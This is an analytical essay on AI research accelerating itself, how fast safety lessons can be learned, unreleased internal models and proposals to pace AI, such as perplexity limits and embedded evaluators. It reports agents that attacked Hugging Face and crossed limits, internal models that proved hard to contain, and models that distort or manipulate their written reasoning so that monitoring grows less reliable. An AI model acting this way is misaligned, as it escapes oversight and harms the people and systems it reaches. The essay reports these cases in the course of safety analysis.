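When AI does AI research, progress speeds up only if each generation increases research speed by a larger percentage than the work needed for the next generation grows. Suppose that developers now need three months per generation, and that each generation makes research 25 percent faster. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next one takes 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 months, the one after it 1.9, and ten generations take about 13 months instead of 30. But improvements may get harder to find. If each generation takes 25 percent more work than the last, the interval stays at three months. If the work grows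 faster than that, progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from one company. Until June 2026, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

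The same figures show why the loop may not accelerate out of control soon. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power also limits how many experiments anyone can run.

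If AI speeds up research, it can speed up safety research too. It can search millions of transcripts for a fault or test a hundred remedies, but it can't speed up every step. Suppose a lesson takes six months to learn, with two months of technical work and four months of waiting for a rare fault to appear in use, for outsiders to investigate it, and for customers or regulators to act. Suppose also that AI progress becomes four times as fast, which is within the range MacAskill expected once AI fully automates AI research.

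| | Time to learn | Time per generation | Generations that pass meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 6 months | 3 months | 2 |
| Faster progress, same speed of learning | 6 months | 0.75 months | 8 |
| Technical safety work is also four times as fast | 4.5 months | 0.75 months | 6 |
| Every step of learning is four times as fast | 1.5 months | 0.75 months | 2 |

Speeding up the technical work reduces the gap only from eight generations to six, because most of the time is spent waiting. With these numbers, cutting the wait from four months to one would reduce the gap to four generations, even if the technical work stayed as slow as before. Prompt incident reports and investigators who already have access might therefore do more for the fifth condition than a larger safety team.

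### Two warnings from inside the industry

In September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that safety work was falling behind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

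Pachocki mainly worries that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, but this works reliably only in situations like those the training covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not try to manipulate people into helping them, but they crossed other limits. Developers can instead steer a model towards the examples of good behaviour in the text it first learned from. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort decent-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

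Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies on reading the reasoning its models write. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that models have no incentive to hide their thoughts. Pachocki reports that reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix it with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter when they don't write any reasoning down.

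Pachocki thinks OpenAI has learned something from experience. He writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The danger is that alignment improves steadily but intelligence improves faster.

He also points out that progress on safety has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing. This limits what a slowdown can achieve, since researchers may be able to learn some lessons only once stronger models exist.

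Amodei is more hopeful about extra time because he thinks current models can already teach researchers so much. His essay of the same month asks developers to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, citing the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

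Both men have commercial interests. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a limit on everyone's progress would suit whoever is ahead. But they have seen results that outsiders cannot check, and Pachocki admits in his essay that the method his company depends on most has weaknesses. Their forecasts may be wrong, but it would be odd for outsiders to be confident that there is enough time to learn when the people doing the work are not.

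### Models that never leave the company

The public may also lose sight of the most capable systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people say both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. According to them, many employees no longer believe anyone can release the models safely. Some want future leading models to be used only within the company, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

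Internal deployment keeps criminals from using a model and lets the company study it before anyone depends on it, but it also removes most of the experience that the claim relies on. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10 million sessions. If the public runs 100 million sessions a day, the fault appears about ten times a day. If only the developer's staff use the model, for 100,000 sessions a day, it appears about once every 100 days. No one outside the company sees it, and the company may have a newer model by then.

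Outsiders also miss the intermediate steps. If a company keeps its best models to itself for a year and then releases one, its customers jump four or five versions at once. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Most people learned from an announcement that AI could do this, with no chance to get used to the model first.

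Meanwhile, the developer's own systems are exposed, because an internal model works with the company's source code, its computers and the training runs for its successor. The model starts with access to a crucial resource, the process of building AI, while the grid controller in the first section had to earn that kind of access over ten years. Its effects may not stay inside the company either. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model.

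In response to the report, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. That is the right principle, and OpenAI's requirements for research models, published the week before, take a similar approach. But outsiders can see when a company delays a release, while they have to trust the company about how it uses a model internally.

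### Proposals for buying time

People can improve the odds either by slowing AI down or by learning faster. Most current proposals do some of each.

| Proposal | What people could learn | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | How training produces a fault, and what goes wrong inside a company | Anthropic has begun, voluntarily |
| White House accord | What audits of the largest US developers find | Six companies have signed; voluntary |
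| Shared limits tied to perplexity | How models behave at one level before developers go beyond it | Proposed, with no limit or date |
| Legislation on Amodei's five principles | Risks and test results that companies could no longer keep to themselves | Proposed |
| US–China incident hotline | Serious failures in the other country | The White House has taken steps to set it up |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents in many countries | Proposed for 2027 |

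Embedded evaluators are the first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan. An outside group such as METR would have lasting access to a company, much like an employee's. It would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they are trained. Similarly, government supervisors in banking work alongside a bank's staff.

This would remove some of the delay. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, weeks after the attack, and could not investigate the training. An evaluator who was already there could have started in early July. But bank supervisors can also order a bank to change its practices. Evaluators without a regulator behind them can report a danger but can't make the company act on it.

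In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support, since competition law may treat rivals that agree to hold back their products as a cartel. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's, and it depends on being able to verify that they comply.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would pace the most advanced AI more generally. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could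 build AI safely.

### How perplexity could set a limit

A speed limit needs a speedometer, and on November 22 Pachocki proposed one. Language models start their training by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Perplexity measures how well a model does this on text it hasn't seen. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

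A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would score ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI has now published its own log-perplexities. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news report, adds that OpenAI measured them on its internal source code. In perplexity, this is a fall from about 2.7 equally likely choices to fewer than 2.3. Over that seemingly small fall, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level hacking and results on open problems in mathematics.

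In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They would promise not to go below an agreed level until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. While developers waited, researchers could study models that stayed roughly as capable as when the study began, as the fifth condition requires.

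Limiting perplexity has a practical advantage over limiting computing power. AI research increasingly finds ways to get more from the same computers, so a fixed limit on computing power would restrict AI less over time. Perplexity reflects those gains, at least in the first stage of training. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural measure to track and limit.

However, it leaves out everything that happens after that stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores and wants other companies to do the same, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training, including the shift to models that reason before they answer, so a limit on perplexity would hardly have slowed it. Scores are also hard to compare between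 companies because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a limit would miss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on a broad index of capabilities from its perplexity and its release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so

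6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52 percent

of the progress would continue under a limit. The uncertainty is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to the leading companies' models. If a limit made later training the only way to compete, they would put far more effort into it.

Even developing at half speed would help. In the example with no speed-up from AI, developers would need almost six months per generation instead of three, and a lesson that takes six months to learn would arrive one generation late instead of two. But a company could game the measure. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is.

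A more basic difficulty is deciding where to put the limit. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A limit gives people time to learn only if it comes before the dangerous abilities, and past scores can't be used to predict where those will appear. Pachocki sensibly wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which would have to include tests for particular abilities, such as hacking.

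### Voluntary promises

The agreement with the most signatures so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that they agreed to internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

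Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but mostly fair while the accord remains voluntary. External audits could still be very useful if the auditors publish their findings, because other developers could then learn about a fault before it occurs in their own systems.

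In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of these, disclosure bears most directly on learning from incidents. Under such a rule, Australia might have heard about the breach of its Medicare portal in June instead of September. But Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles, so the fastest route to binding rules in Britain now depends on negotiations among governments.

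### Will anyone slow down?

Pachocki's September essay shows how competition works against all of this. He doubts that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research, at least in the short term. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Someone at any other leading company could reason the same way. Pachocki wants governments to make coordination a top priority, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that he also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI.

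Some employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. The companies' record is better than that fear suggests, but not by enough to settle whether they would hold back. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2 percent for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction slowed the model that seemed dangerous, as OpenAI intended,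 but a limit on one model may simply move the work to others. OpenAI suggests that anyone who discusses the pace of AI should also decide what to do with the computers that a limit frees. Safety research would be an obvious use.

Verification is harder between rival countries. An evaluator embedded in an AI company can inspect its training runs, but nobody has that access inside a rival country's secret laboratory. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The same worry could weaken any limit on the pace of AI development that only democracies observe, unless their lead is large enough that they can slow down for safety and still stay ahead.

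Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders need them to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. He describes the present as a narrow window for repairing critical systems with the best models available. Project Glasswing supports this, but it also shows that installing repairs takes longer than finding flaws. If that remains true, defenders may benefit more from another six months with a model they already have than from a better model. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

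Kapoor and colleagues would say that most of this concerns how fast new models appear, when people and organisations set the pace of AI's effects. In their view, a hospital that takes five years to adopt a model has five years to learn about it, however many newer models come out in the meantime. This is persuasive for hospitals but much less so for AI companies, which use each model to help develop the next as soon as it is useful. Slow adoption also can't protect an organisation from agents it has not adopted, such as those that broke into Hugging Face's servers.
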